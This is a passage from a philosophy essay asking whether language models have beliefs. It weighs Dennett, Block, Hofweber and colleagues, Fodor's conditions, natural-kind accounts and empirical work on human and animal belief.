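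Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it wouldn't move and made up a belief and a desire to match. A thermostat responds to things, and Dennett is willing to count it as an extreme case of a believer, but he points out that its "beliefs" have little content. The same device connected to different equipment could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so all we can say is that it believes some A is too F and will do K about it.

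Suppose we improve the thermostat by giving it an eye that can spot people shivering and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. We teach it enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. We also have it shop around for fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to interpret the device's states as being about water or trains. Eventually only one interpretation is workable, and Dennett thinks we then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

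Dennett endorses a similar comparison that McCarthy made with codebreaking. A very short coded message may have several solutions that make sense, but a long one almost never does. A thermostat is like a very short message, because its behavior is so simple that several different sets of beliefs could fit it.

This answers part of Searle's objection, because the number of interpretations that fit a system is a fact about the system, and observers can't change it by taking a different attitude. But Searle wanted a boundary, and Dennett says there is "no magic moment" between the thermostat and us, only differences of degree, though very large ones.

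It isn't obvious where a language model belongs on this scale. A model's state about Canberra may have thousands of connections to its states about parliament, Australia and other capitals, too many to plausibly reinterpret as being about trains. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred beliefs generally predict a model's outputs better when the model is more capable. Yet most of Dennett's improvements give the thermostat new ways to sense the room and act on it, and a model that only reads and writes text can do neither. Dennett never had to decide how far connections among internal states can make up for a lack of sensing and acting.

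Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett could have drawn a boundary after all. His "unity condition" allows us to ascribe beliefs only when they bring together behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, and that rule covers everything it does, we have no reason to add that it thinks there is food about. Another animal might get food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, so that these episodes share only that each was a chance to eat. We then need "it thinks this will get it food" to see what they have in common.

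Bennett accepts that having beliefs is a matter of degree, but says that some things can be too low on the scale to count as having any. A thermostat is one of them, because the rule "it switches the heat on when the temperature drops below the setting" covers all its behaviour. The same rule covers thermostats with different mechanisms, which weakens McCarthy's argument from what they have in common. A model that answers "Canberra" only when the question is worded one way would be too low on the scale too. One that also uses this fact to correct a quiz, book a flight to see parliament and answer in Portuguese would be a much better candidate.

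In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald apply interpretationism to language models. They acknowledge that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, desires and intentions, and note that spiders and fish also have them under many other theories. They don't see this as a problem because, on their reading, crediting a model with beliefs doesn't settle whether it is intelligent or conscious.

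But they don't think that interpretationism ascribes beliefs to everything. For them, ascribing beliefs is a good explanation only if it is accurate enough, makes predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and is easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use, but it doesn't predict when an apple will want to fall. They don't discuss thermostats in detail, but ascribing beliefs to one would seem to fail a comparison with rival explanations, because a rule about temperature is just as easy to use and at least as accurate.

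### Block's stored conversations

Thermostats and lecterns are easy to exclude because they do so little. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that does everything a person could do in a typed conversation. A huge team of programmers writes out and stores every possible hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random, and prints its second sentence. After the user replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

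This machine could tell a user that the capital of Australia is Canberra and keep correcting anyone who insisted on Sydney. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did the thinking and the machine only looks up their replies. By intelligence he means being able to think at all, so the example applies to belief as well.

Nobody could build Block's lookup table. He supposes that there are about 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block accepts this because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary counterexample is enough for that.

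The number does matter for language models, because no model has room for such a table. A model that gives sensible answers to many kinds of new questions therefore can't be looking up every answer, though it could be looking up some. Block also imagines a hybrid that combines a much smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's. It might do about as well as most people, since people get bored and lose track of the conversation. The capital of Australia is the sort of fact that a hybrid would have in its table.

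Block's machine is a harder case for interpretationists than the thermostat. Lederman and Mahowald say that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, it would have no beliefs, because we would predict its mistakes better by treating it as a lookup table. But Block's machine doesn't make ELIZA's mistakes, and its table is much too big to use for prediction. The description "It believes that Canberra is the capital" would be accurate, widely applicable and easy to use. So interpretationists seem to have to accept either that the machine has beliefs or that its inner processes matter. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects this choice and traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not to its inner processes.

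Block also considers a version of the triviality objection aimed at the sceptic. The objection is that we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, so a sceptic who adds a condition about internal processes is just giving "intelligent" a new meaning. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. When we learn this, we stop thinking that Jones is a genius, but we haven't changed what we mean by the word. Our ordinary concept already allowed that a good performance might be copied from someone else.

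Searle's best-known example resembles Block's but is meant to prove much more. Searle imagines sitting in a room and following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that no program could be enough for understanding. Block objects only to machines whose processing is too poor, and he expects an intelligent machine to have general methods of learning and solving problems. If Searle is right, no condition on how a program processes its states could turn them into beliefs, whereas Block's narrower objection makes it worth asking which conditions would.

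### Use, error and inference

One argument that language models have beliefs is that they know Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) reject this argument in *Are Language Models Rational?* because we can learn things from an object that doesn't know them. We can learn about the world from a dictionary, or which animals have passed from tracks in the snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

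Unlike a believer, the snow doesn't do anything with the tracks. So we could require that a system *use* a state before we count the state as a belief. This requirement excludes the snow and the dictionary, and it isn't arbitrary, because Fodor's second condition already requires causal powers. A thermostat easily meets it, since its reading turns the heat on. Experiments on their internal states are needed to tell whether language models use the information that researchers find inside them.

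If we put the dictionary on a phone with a search box, it might meet the condition after all, because the phone finds the right entry and displays it, and so in a sense uses it. Block's machine uses its table in the same way. If retrieval counts as use, the condition excludes very few electronic devices.

Another condition is that the state can be wrong. If a prankster makes tracks in the snow with a carved stamp, they can mislead a hunter, but it is the hunter who is wrong, since the tracks are only what the stamp left. Bennett considers the possibility of error too important to leave out of even a first sketch of what an animal believes. The condition also follows from Fodor's requirement that a belief be true or false of something.

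Requiring that a system can be wrong does not clearly exclude thermostats. McCarthy's list of a thermostat's beliefs is about the room, so the thermostat is wrong when a child holds a candle near it. But its behaviour fits equally well with a belief about the air next to it, and that belief would be right. Dictionaries meet the requirement because they contain misprints.

To exclude the rest, we need to require that the state combine with other states in inference. McCarthy says that a thermostat doesn't reason, and he calls its beliefs consistent because they are independent of one another. The entries in a dictionary don't combine with one another until someone reads them.

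Block's machine seems to reason, but it has no single state about Australia's capital that its various answers depend on. If we changed "Canberra" to "Sydney" in one of the conversations stored in its table, it would still treat Canberra as the capital in every other conversation. In a person or a model that really had the belief, changing the belief ought to change all of these answers.

Defenders of F-belief have a reason to require inference beyond the fact that language models seem good at it and thermostats aren't. Fodor's third condition says that the generalisations of everyday psychology must be largely true of a belief, and many of those generalisations are about inference. He published it in 1987, decades before ChatGPT. Block warns that if we patch a definition just to exclude one counterexample, we can never be sure that the next one won't need another patch. The three conditions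 so far spell out what Fodor had already asked for, so they aren't patches.

Fodor's "largely", however, does not specify how much inference is required, so anyone who wants an exact threshold between a thermostat and a person has to choose one. This leaves some room to pick a threshold that gives the result they want, but a thermostat would still not count as having beliefs, because it makes no inferences.

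### Truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues propose a further condition: a state is a belief only if its being false is enough to make it defective. Of the four conditions, this is the only one that might separate some language models from others. They assume for the sake of argument that models have internal states that represent the world, and ask whether any of these are beliefs. Imagining also represents the world, but someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if they aren't one. Someone who believes it has made a mistake, even if the belief makes them a more confident cook.

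They then argue that a purely pretrained model has no such states:

1. A state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.
2. Whether a state in a model is defective depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A purely pretrained model is supposed to predict how text continues.
4. So its states are defective only when they make its predictions worse, and not simply because they are false.
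5. So none of its states are beliefs.

This would hold even if the model had built a detailed picture of the world. An accurate picture will usually help it predict text, but a simpler, inaccurate one might sometimes help more and would then fully serve its purpose.

Most people use models that have had further training, and Hofweber and colleagues think this can affect whether the models have beliefs. When human raters reward truthful answers, training favours internal states that contribute to truthfulness, and truth can become part of what those states are for. The same could happen if developers connected a model to a camera, or pretrained it on text they had selected for being true, though text that was true by luck wouldn't be enough. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models "might well have beliefs".

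The table shows which cases each condition would exclude if we applied it alone.

| Case | The system uses the state | The state can be wrong | It combines with others in inference | Truth is its standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks in snow | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Printed dictionary | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Thermostat | Allowed | Allowed, if its state is about the room | Excluded | Allowed |
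| Block's machine | Allowed, if retrieval is use | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Purely pretrained model | Depends on experiments | Allowed, if its states have content | Depends on experiments | Excluded, according to Hofweber and colleagues |
| Suitably fine-tuned model | Depends on experiments | Allowed, if its states have content | Depends on experiments | Possibly allowed |
| Schoolteacher in Perth | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

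In the last column, oddly, thermostats and dictionaries meet the truth condition, while a pretrained model that can discuss Australian politics doesn't. This follows if the standard is what each thing is supposed to do. A dictionary entry is defective if it is false, because people make dictionaries to be accurate, and a thermostat that registers "too cold" in a hot room is faulty for that reason alone. Block's machine fails because its programmers wanted sensible replies, which needn't be true. Hofweber and colleagues don't claim that the condition is sufficient for belief, so they aren't committed to saying that dictionaries have beliefs. But the condition clearly doesn't measure how close something is to having a mind.

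### Does the truth condition work?

The inference from a model's purpose to the purpose of its states is questionable. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms leave descendants. If the purpose of a process set the standard for every state it produces, our own states would be defective only when they hindered reproduction, even if they were false, and people wouldn't have beliefs either.

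If being accurate became the function of many of our states because their accuracy helps us survive, a pretrained model's states might have the same function, because accuracy helps the model predict text. For example, an accurate idea of where parliament sits makes text about Australian politics easier to predict. Hofweber and colleagues will say that a false state would still be fine if it predicted text better, but a false state that helped our ancestors survive would have been fine in the same sense.

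Pretrained models may differ from humans because pretraining also rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes about the capital. The truth norm for humans might also come from something other than evolution, such as the way people correct one another. Fine-tuning by human raters resembles this correction more than pretraining does. But Hofweber and colleagues would need to develop one of these ideas to show that pretrained models differ from us in this respect.

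A second difficulty is that the argument makes belief depend on why developers chose the training text. Suppose two companies train models in the same way on the same text. Company A chose the text because fact-checkers had approved every page, and Company B chose it because it was cheap. The resulting models are identical, but according to the argument, Company A's model may have beliefs and Company B's doesn't.

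Lederman and Mahowald use a similar pair to argue against the idea that a model's words get their meaning from its developers' intentions. In their example, one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, another builds the same model as a chatbot, and it seems odd to say that only the chatbot's text means anything. Bennett gives a more general reason for doubt. For centuries before anyone had heard of evolution, people ascribed beliefs to animals based on what the animals did in different surroundings, without assuming anything about how they came to be that way.

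Hofweber and colleagues can reply that functions often do depend on history. A locksmith's key has the function of opening a door, while a scrap of metal that happens to have the same shape does not, even though it opens the door just as well. But we can predict how Team B's model will answer a question without knowing why the team bought the text. The minimal definition is about content and effects, and the two models have the same effects.

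Fine-tuning may also not give the argument enough support. As Hofweber and colleagues point out, raters reward what they *believe* to be true. If the raters all thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, training would favour "Sydney". They add that raters can also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. A state that tracks what users like to hear could therefore earn rewards without tracking the truth. Training on answers that developers can check, as in mathematics and programming, avoids the problem with raters, but most of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked that way. So even if fine-tuning gives some of a model's states the aim of being true, we can't tell from this which ones.

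We have good reason to want a truth condition, because we need some way to tell believing from imagining, whether or not language models are involved. Philosophers were saying that belief aims at truth decades before ChatGPT existed. Explaining that aim by what developers had in mind causes problems, but we could instead explain it by how the system treats the state. Someone can keep imagining that they are head chef after being told that they aren't, but someone who believes it will normally give up the belief and stop acting on it once the evidence is clear.

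This version of the condition is close to what Fodor's third condition already requires, since everyday psychology includes the generalisation that people tend to revise their beliefs in response to evidence. It also gives the same result for Team A's and Team B's models. Pretrained models could still fail it. For example, a model might continue a geography textbook with "Canberra" and a careless blog with "Sydney", but have no internal mechanism for giving up either answer when the evidence goes against it. It would have learned what two kinds of writer say about Australia's capital without having a belief of its own about which is right.

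## Evidence on whether belief is a natural kind

The reply to the triviality objection works only if states that meet Fodor's conditions share properties that the conditions don't mention, and share them for a common reason. This has to hold for brains and language models together. If it held only for people, human belief would be a natural kind, but calling a model's state about Canberra an F-belief would tell us only that the state meets the conditions.

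No experiment seems to test directly whether belief is a natural kind. Most of the evidence is about humans, and some is about other animals. Philosophers disagree about how much any of it shows and about what a natural kind is.

### Two accounts of natural kinds

An older tradition modeled all natural kinds on gold, which has a single atomic structure. As Posłajko points out, this model doesn't suit psychology. If we define a belief by what it does, we can't assume that all beliefs have the same hidden structure.

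Richard Boyd has a more permissive account, on which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, gives the example of a biological species, which natural selection keeps stable when its surroundings change. Magpies share a shape, a diet, a song and a way of building nests. A magpie that never sings is still a magpie, but a birdwatcher who recognises one by its plumage can usually predict its other traits, because magpies inherit them together.

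To test a definition by Boyd's account, we take things that meet it and look for properties that it doesn't mention. If some of these regularly occur together, we ask what keeps them together. "Valve" fails this test because valves have nothing else of substance in common. "Jade" fails because jewellers use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in chemical composition, so a geologist can't assume that what is true of one is true of the other. F-belief would be like jade if people's states and models' states each had properties that regularly occurred together, but for unrelated reasons.

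Khalidi's version of the account requires a kind to support robust, surprising generalisations, but doesn't require a mechanism. More definitions of belief will meet this standard, but without a mechanism we have less reason to expect a generalisation about humans to hold for something as unfamiliar as a language model.

David Lewis holds that any collection of things, however arbitrary, corresponds to a property, so there is a property that belongs only to teapots, dentists and the Moon. But he considers some properties more natural than others, and the most natural are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Posłajko, who builds on Lewis, counts a category as more natural if its members are objectively similar, if it supports surprising predictions, and if we can explain it in terms of more basic properties.

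Since naturalness comes in degrees, the test we get from Lewis is whether another definition would fit our use of "belief" about as well and pick out a more natural property. Suppose that adding a condition about emotion to Fodor's three conditions picked out states with far more in common. Fodor's definition would then fail the test, even if the states that meet it formed a cluster of some sort.

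Witold Hensel doubts that asking whether belief is a natural kind can settle whether beliefs are real. *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne about Posłajko's book of the same name, explains his worry. If natural kinds have hidden natures, a defender of belief can abandon any claim about beliefs that turns out to be false and say that we were merely wrong about their nature. If we relax the requirements for natural kinds as Boyd does, even categories that depend on human conventions can qualify, so being a natural kind no longer shows that something is real.

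Posłajko answers that we should decide beforehand what we care about, which for him is whether any states both carry content and cause behaviour. Defenders of F-belief could likewise say beforehand which further properties they expect people and models to share, since otherwise no experiment could count against their view.

### Experiments on human belief

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in detail that human beliefs have such further properties. They think that beliefs are stored representations structured like sentences, and that psychologists can discover the laws by which people acquire, store and change them.

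Some of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence is about the structure of beliefs. In experiments from the 1950s, people told to pile up the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pile up the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions pick out the same cards, so a disposition to follow one seems to be a disposition to follow the other. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the sorters' beliefs about the task, since a belief that contains "not" takes more work to apply.

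In a 2012 experiment, people read "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then flashed a "3" too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to "8". Flashing "8" didn't make them quicker to respond to "3", which suggests they were unconsciously drawing an inference rather than just associating the two numbers.

Other experiments examine how people change their minds. In a 1959 study, people spent a long time turning knobs for no reason and then agreed to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Those paid $1 for this lie later reported enjoying the task more than those paid $20. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who had lied for so little money found this hard to reconcile with thinking of themselves as good, and they escaped the discomfort by coming to believe that the task was fun.

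More recent work casts some doubt on this explanation. In *A multi-lab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* (2024), Vaidis and colleagues had people in 39 laboratories write essays against their own views, and gave some of them more choice than others about whether to do so. Dissonance theory predicts that people who chose freely will change their minds more, because they have less of an excuse for what they wrote, but they didn't. Writing such an essay did shift people's attitudes compared with writing a neutral one, though perhaps not because of dissonance.

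Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also rely on studies in which people rank a dozen items, such as albums, and then choose between two they ranked about equally. When they rank everything again, the album they chose tends to move up and the one they rejected tends to move down. This happens even in people with a form of amnesia that prevents them from forming new explicit memories, so they can't be consciously justifying a choice they remember. But rankings are partly random, and the album someone picks is probably one they slightly preferred all along. It would tend to move up in the second ranking even if they hadn't changed their mind.

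Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also give the example of the "sleeper effect", in which people who reject a claim because they distrust its source may come to believe it more strongly over time, as they stop associating it with that source. They think this is easy to explain if people store the claim, and ask why a mere disposition would grow stronger without being exercised.

OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes an experiment in which researchers gave some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it. They told half of each group the truth about whether their cigarettes contained nicotine and lied to the other half. Surprisingly, believing that they were getting nicotine affected the smokers' cravings more than actually getting it did.

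These effects aren't part of Fodor's definition, except for the unconscious inference, which his third condition might lead us to expect. If enough of them hold up, human beliefs have the further properties that Boyd's account requires. Whether beliefs are also stored representations is more controversial. Schwitzgebel objects, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), that each of us could store a huge number of nearly redundant representations of the same facts, and that it is hard to say which ones we do store. For example, does someone who believes that there are eight planets also store the belief that there are fewer than 127? Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we can find out, because people should normally take longer to confirm something they have to work out than something they have stored.

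Their evidence supports the claim that human belief is a natural kind more strongly than the claim that F-belief is one. They count effects such as dissonance as part of what belief is, so the kind they defend is narrower than F-belief. They also accept that a scientific theory of belief will conflict with many everyday ascriptions, whereas Grzankowski and colleagues use everyday ascriptions as evidence about which kind to look for.

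### Whether a neural network can have separate beliefs

Even if people store beliefs separately, a neural network might not. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a butler who tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the assumption that beliefs are separate states with their own contents, and that one can affect what a person does while another has no effect.

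They then trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which gave a number close to 1 for "true" and close to 0 for "false". The network learned all sixteen sentences and also judged two new ones correctly, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". But no single part of the network stored the information that dogs have fur. Each answer depended on many connections, and each connection helped to store many sentences. They argued that it therefore made no sense to ask whether the network had used a particular piece of its knowledge to reach an answer.

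Network B learned the same sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs", yet the two networks' connection strengths differed in many places. When a person learns that fish have eggs, by contrast, we expect most of their other beliefs to stay as they were. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that, to someone who builds such networks, all the possible networks that store the information that dogs have fur are just a "chaotically disjunctive set".

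They argued that if human memory works in the same way, then beliefs don't exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They took no position on whether it does.

The comparison of Networks A and B is the weaker part of the argument. Networks with different connections can still be similar at another level of description, although someone has to find the similarities. For example, an ecologist can find features that all predators share even if an anatomist finds none, because predators such as spiders and sharks have very different bodies.

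The Clouseau example is harder to answer because it bears directly on Fodor's second condition. If nothing in a model corresponds specifically to the information that Canberra is the capital, then the model has no state with that content that could have causal powers. One suggestion is that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units while the network processes the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that this pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it.

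They concede that a network might store sentences separately in some unnoticed way. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knows the system can still delete that sentence without changing the others. They admit that finding something similar in a neural network would seriously undermine their argument. In 1990 they could fairly say that critics had given no reason to expect this, but researchers can now look inside language models for such states and for signs that belief-like properties cluster in them.

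### Posłajko's case against a kind

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko concludes that beliefs exist but aren't real. On his view, we can truly say that a schoolteacher in Perth believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, just as we can truly say that she is sitting on a chair. But beliefs, like chairs, aren't a natural kind, which is why he doesn't count them as real.

One of his reasons is that cognitive scientists disagree about how to detect beliefs and use the word for states that play many different roles. He suspects they are studying several mechanisms under one name. Delusions and religious convictions, for example, can both survive a great deal of contrary evidence. According to OECS, some researchers conclude that religious and political convictions are a different kind of state from ordinary beliefs. Others think these convictions do respond to evidence, but that something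 else, such as a wish to protect one's self-image, hides the response.

Posłajko also argues that we can predict very little from a single belief. Someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to swim, or may plunge in because they like cold water. We can expect everyone who has this belief to say so or nod when the subject comes up, but not much else.

Zawidzki replies that if ascribing beliefs didn't help us predict what people do, it would be hard to explain why we ascribe them all the time. For example, a detective who wants to trick a suspect into revealing where stolen money is has to keep track of what the suspect believes the police know. Her plan may depend on a prediction that would surprise anyone who hadn't kept track of those beliefs. Zawidzki also compares belief to money. What counts as money depends on what people want and believe, but economists can still use the category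 to make surprising predictions.

Posłajko answers that much of people's ability to predict one another may depend on unconscious processes that don't involve the concept of belief. He cites anthropological work, discussed by Annemarie Kalis, on communities whose members get along well without explaining behaviour by inner causes.

Even if Posłajko were wrong about this, the detective example would help defenders of F-belief only a little, because Fodor's third condition already requires the behaviour the detective relies on.

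Posłajko's position depends on the rule that we should doubt that belief is a natural kind until someone finds surprising generalisations about it, and he says that nobody has yet. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum list several candidates, so the disagreement is partly about how good these are. Some look fragile, and others are too specific, such as the nicotine result, which is about one belief and one drug. But a lack of good evidence for a kind isn't evidence against one, and Posłajko accepts that the question is open.

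### Selection and social commitments

Zawidzki thinks Posłajko is wrong to expect the mechanism to be part of cognitive architecture. Boyd's account allows other mechanisms, and Zawidzki suggests two.

Dennett held that treating creatures as rational believers works because evolution tends to design them well. If so, the many small changes that natural selection preserves could keep a pattern of rational behaviour stable even if no part of the brain corresponds to a single belief. Zawidzki gives the same explanation of why we can predict a chess program by assuming that it will make the best move, although its good design comes from programmers.

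His other mechanism is social and comes from Robert Brandom's work on language. When someone says that Cleveland is north of Columbus, they commit themselves to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people hold them to it. If a friend says that she believes a team will lose but bets on it to win, we can ask her to explain herself or change her bet without having to conclude that she never had the belief. Because communities train their members to honour such commitments, we can predict that someone who makes one will usually act on its consequences.

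Curry takes a similar position in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* and argues that any reason to say socially constructed beliefs exist is also a reason to call them real. Posłajko thinks that Curry confuses being able to apply a category truthfully with being able to use it to make predictions. Posłajko regards "believer that the sea is cold" as a thin social role, like "head of state", because we accept so many reasons for not behaving as expected.

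Both of Zawidzki's suggestions might extend to language models. Training, like evolution, preserves changes that improve performance. Users also complain when a model contradicts itself, and developers can train it to be more consistent, although the model is less clearly a member of the community than the friend is.

But neither suggestion supports F-belief in particular. Fodor requires beliefs to be internal states with causal powers. Dennett denied that beliefs are concrete internal causes, and a commitment is a social status rather than an internal state. Zawidzki accepts that both proposals substantially revise the everyday concept of belief, and says any coherent theory must do so. A theory that treats beliefs as a real kind could therefore be right even if F-belief is not a real kind.

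### Belief in animals

Animals are a useful comparison for language models because in both cases we have to decide how far to extend a category we know best from humans. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), Nicolas Porot's abstract for a talk at ESPP, a conference on philosophy and psychology, proposes two criteria for animal belief. The animal should have at least some representations structured like language, and it should form, store and update them much as humans do.

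As evidence of structure, Porot cites studies of logical reasoning in a grey parrot, chimpanzees and baboons, and tentative signs of abstract representation in bees. Honeybees appear to place zero in order with other numbers, and bumblebees can recognise by touch an object they have only seen, and by sight one they have only touched. On updating, Porot expects dissonance to occur in other species if it is a regular feature of human belief. Researchers have reported that various animals value something more after working for it, or after choosing it over an alternative. The animal evidence on choices may have the same weakness as the human evidence, since a monkey that picks one sweet over another may have liked it better all along.

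Porot concludes that a vast number of species probably have beliefs, but there is no sharp line between those that do and those that don't. An animal might reason logically without showing any other sign of a language of thought, or might update its representations in some human ways and not in others. Porot attributes this fuzziness to belief being a natural kind. That makes sense on Boyd's account, because a creature can have some of the properties in a cluster without the others.

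Critics may call it chauvinistic to measure other minds against ours. Porot answers that if belief is a natural kind, it is reasonable to start with the members we understand best, and that we may later have to describe the kind more broadly because of what we discover about animals. This is a good answer if belief is a natural kind, but it isn't evidence that belief is one.

Porot sets a higher minimum for belief than Grzankowski and colleagues do. Fodor's three conditions don't require a system to store and revise its representations as humans do, so a language model might meet all three and still be a borderline case for Porot. Defenders of F-belief can take some encouragement from the bees, however. The last common ancestor of bees and humans lived more than 500 million years ago. If something like belief evolved separately in both, selection can produce the same cluster in very different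 brains.

### How broad the kind could be

Grzankowski and colleagues compare "belief" to "plant" to ask which kind best fits the everyday word. The comparison also suggests how to reconcile F-belief with the evidence about humans. Green plants form a natural kind, and so does the branch of green plants that includes everything from mosses to oaks. Human belief, including any tendency to dissonance, could likewise be a narrower kind within the wider kind of F-belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would then be describing the narrower kind, and Fodor the wider one.

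But a group can contain a natural kind without being one. Mosquitoes are a natural kind, but the group of things that keep people awake at night, which includes mosquitoes, coffee and car alarms, is not. So even strong evidence that human belief is a natural kind wouldn't show that F-belief is. There would also have to be some reason why F-beliefs in brains and in language models belong to the same kind.

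Botanists group green plants together because the plants share an ancestor, from which they inherited photosynthesis. Kelp also photosynthesizes and looks like a plant, but its ancestors acquired the ability by engulfing another alga, and botanists put it on a different branch of the tree of life. Brains and language models have no common ancestor, so if ancestry were the test, a language model would be more like kelp. Grzankowski and colleagues don't say what would replace ancestry in the case of belief.

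Systems that do similar jobs may face similar constraints. Bird and aeroplane wings have no common ancestor, but both stall, suddenly losing lift, if they meet the air at too steep an angle. The physics of air makes stalling a risk for both, even though it isn't part of what we mean by "wing". Similarly, all systems that store many facts in a limited space and have to combine them to answer new questions may share certain weaknesses.

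False memories might be one of these weaknesses. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" often confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Grzankowski and colleagues note a parallel with language models that state plausible falsehoods combining closely associated ideas. They are discussing whether such errors count against a model's having a mind, and they don't claim to have found a shared mechanism. Finding one would provide the kind of evidence that F-belief needs.

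Models may also share features with people because they learn from human writing. People wrote most of that text because of what they believed, so a model that learns to predict it may acquire some of the patterns in human belief. If that is the whole explanation, we should expect models to share the effects of belief that show up in writing and to lack many of the others. Shared effects that leave little trace in writing would therefore be much better evidence of a common mechanism than the mistake about Moses and the Ark.

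Even if such a mechanism exists, a wider kind usually supports fewer predictions than a narrower one. A botanist who learns only that something is a green plant can expect it to contain chlorophyll, but not to have roots or flowers. Similarly, someone who learns that a model F-believes Canberra is the capital might be able to predict that it will sometimes confuse Canberra with other capitals, but not that it will mind being corrected.

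## Whether a definition can avoid triviality without a natural kind

Many useful words don't pick out natural kinds. "Weed" covers dandelions, bindweed and some grasses, which have little in common except that gardeners don't want them, but it is still informative to say that a lawn is full of weeds. So it could be reasonable to define belief by Fodor's conditions, or by others as undemanding, even if F-belief is no more of a kind than Posłajko's heads of state. A defender might argue that the definition is useful, or that it captures a real pattern in what models do. Other philosophers openly invent a new term and claim nothing more for it. Others deny that they are redefining "believe", because they think it already has an undemanding meaning in English.

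### Usefulness

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap gave four tests for an explication, the sort of definition that replaces a vague concept with a better one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that we can use it in most of the same cases. It should be exact, with clear rules for applying it. It should be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means it appears in many general laws. It should also be as simple as the other tests allow. Carnap's example is "fish", which people once used for whales as well as salmon, since both live in water. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, because they could make many more generalizations about these animals than about everything that lives in water.

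The similarity test alone rules out defining "belief" as having atomic number 79. A concept can pass the fruitfulness test without picking out a natural kind. For example, doctors count an adult as obese if their weight in kilograms, divided by the square of their height in metres, is 30 or more. The cutoff of 30 doesn't mark a natural boundary, and the definition misclassifies some muscular rugby players, but it still helps doctors predict who will develop diabetes.

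Fodor's conditions do well on simplicity and fairly well on similarity, since they give the expected answer for the sleeping schoolteacher and for most other people. They do badly on exactness because Fodor never said how much "largely true" requires. Schwitzgebel, whose conditions for belief* are also vague, doesn't consider vagueness a fault. He points out that extraversion has no exact boundary either and recommends that we ascribe a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for our purposes.

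To pass the fruitfulness test, F-beliefs have to help us predict what a model will do. They can do this even though Fodor's third condition already requires a belief to have its usual effects, because nobody can check all of those effects in advance. A cook who has watched a few lumps of sugar dissolve calls sugar soluble and expects the next lump to dissolve too, even though soluble substances needn't have anything else in common. Similarly, an engineer who tries fifty prompts and concludes that a travel assistant F-believes Canberra is the capital is predicting how it will respond to thousands of prompts that nobody has tried. That prediction could be wrong, so the ascription isn't trivial.

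P. F. Strawson thought explication changes the subject. In a 1963 essay on Carnap's methods, he argued that a scientific replacement for an everyday concept does not help people puzzled by the original. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, but a microtome, a laboratory instrument, is better for cutting very thin slices of tissue. This is a good answer for an engineer who wants to predict a companion app's next message, but it doesn't help someone who wonders what the app really thinks of them.

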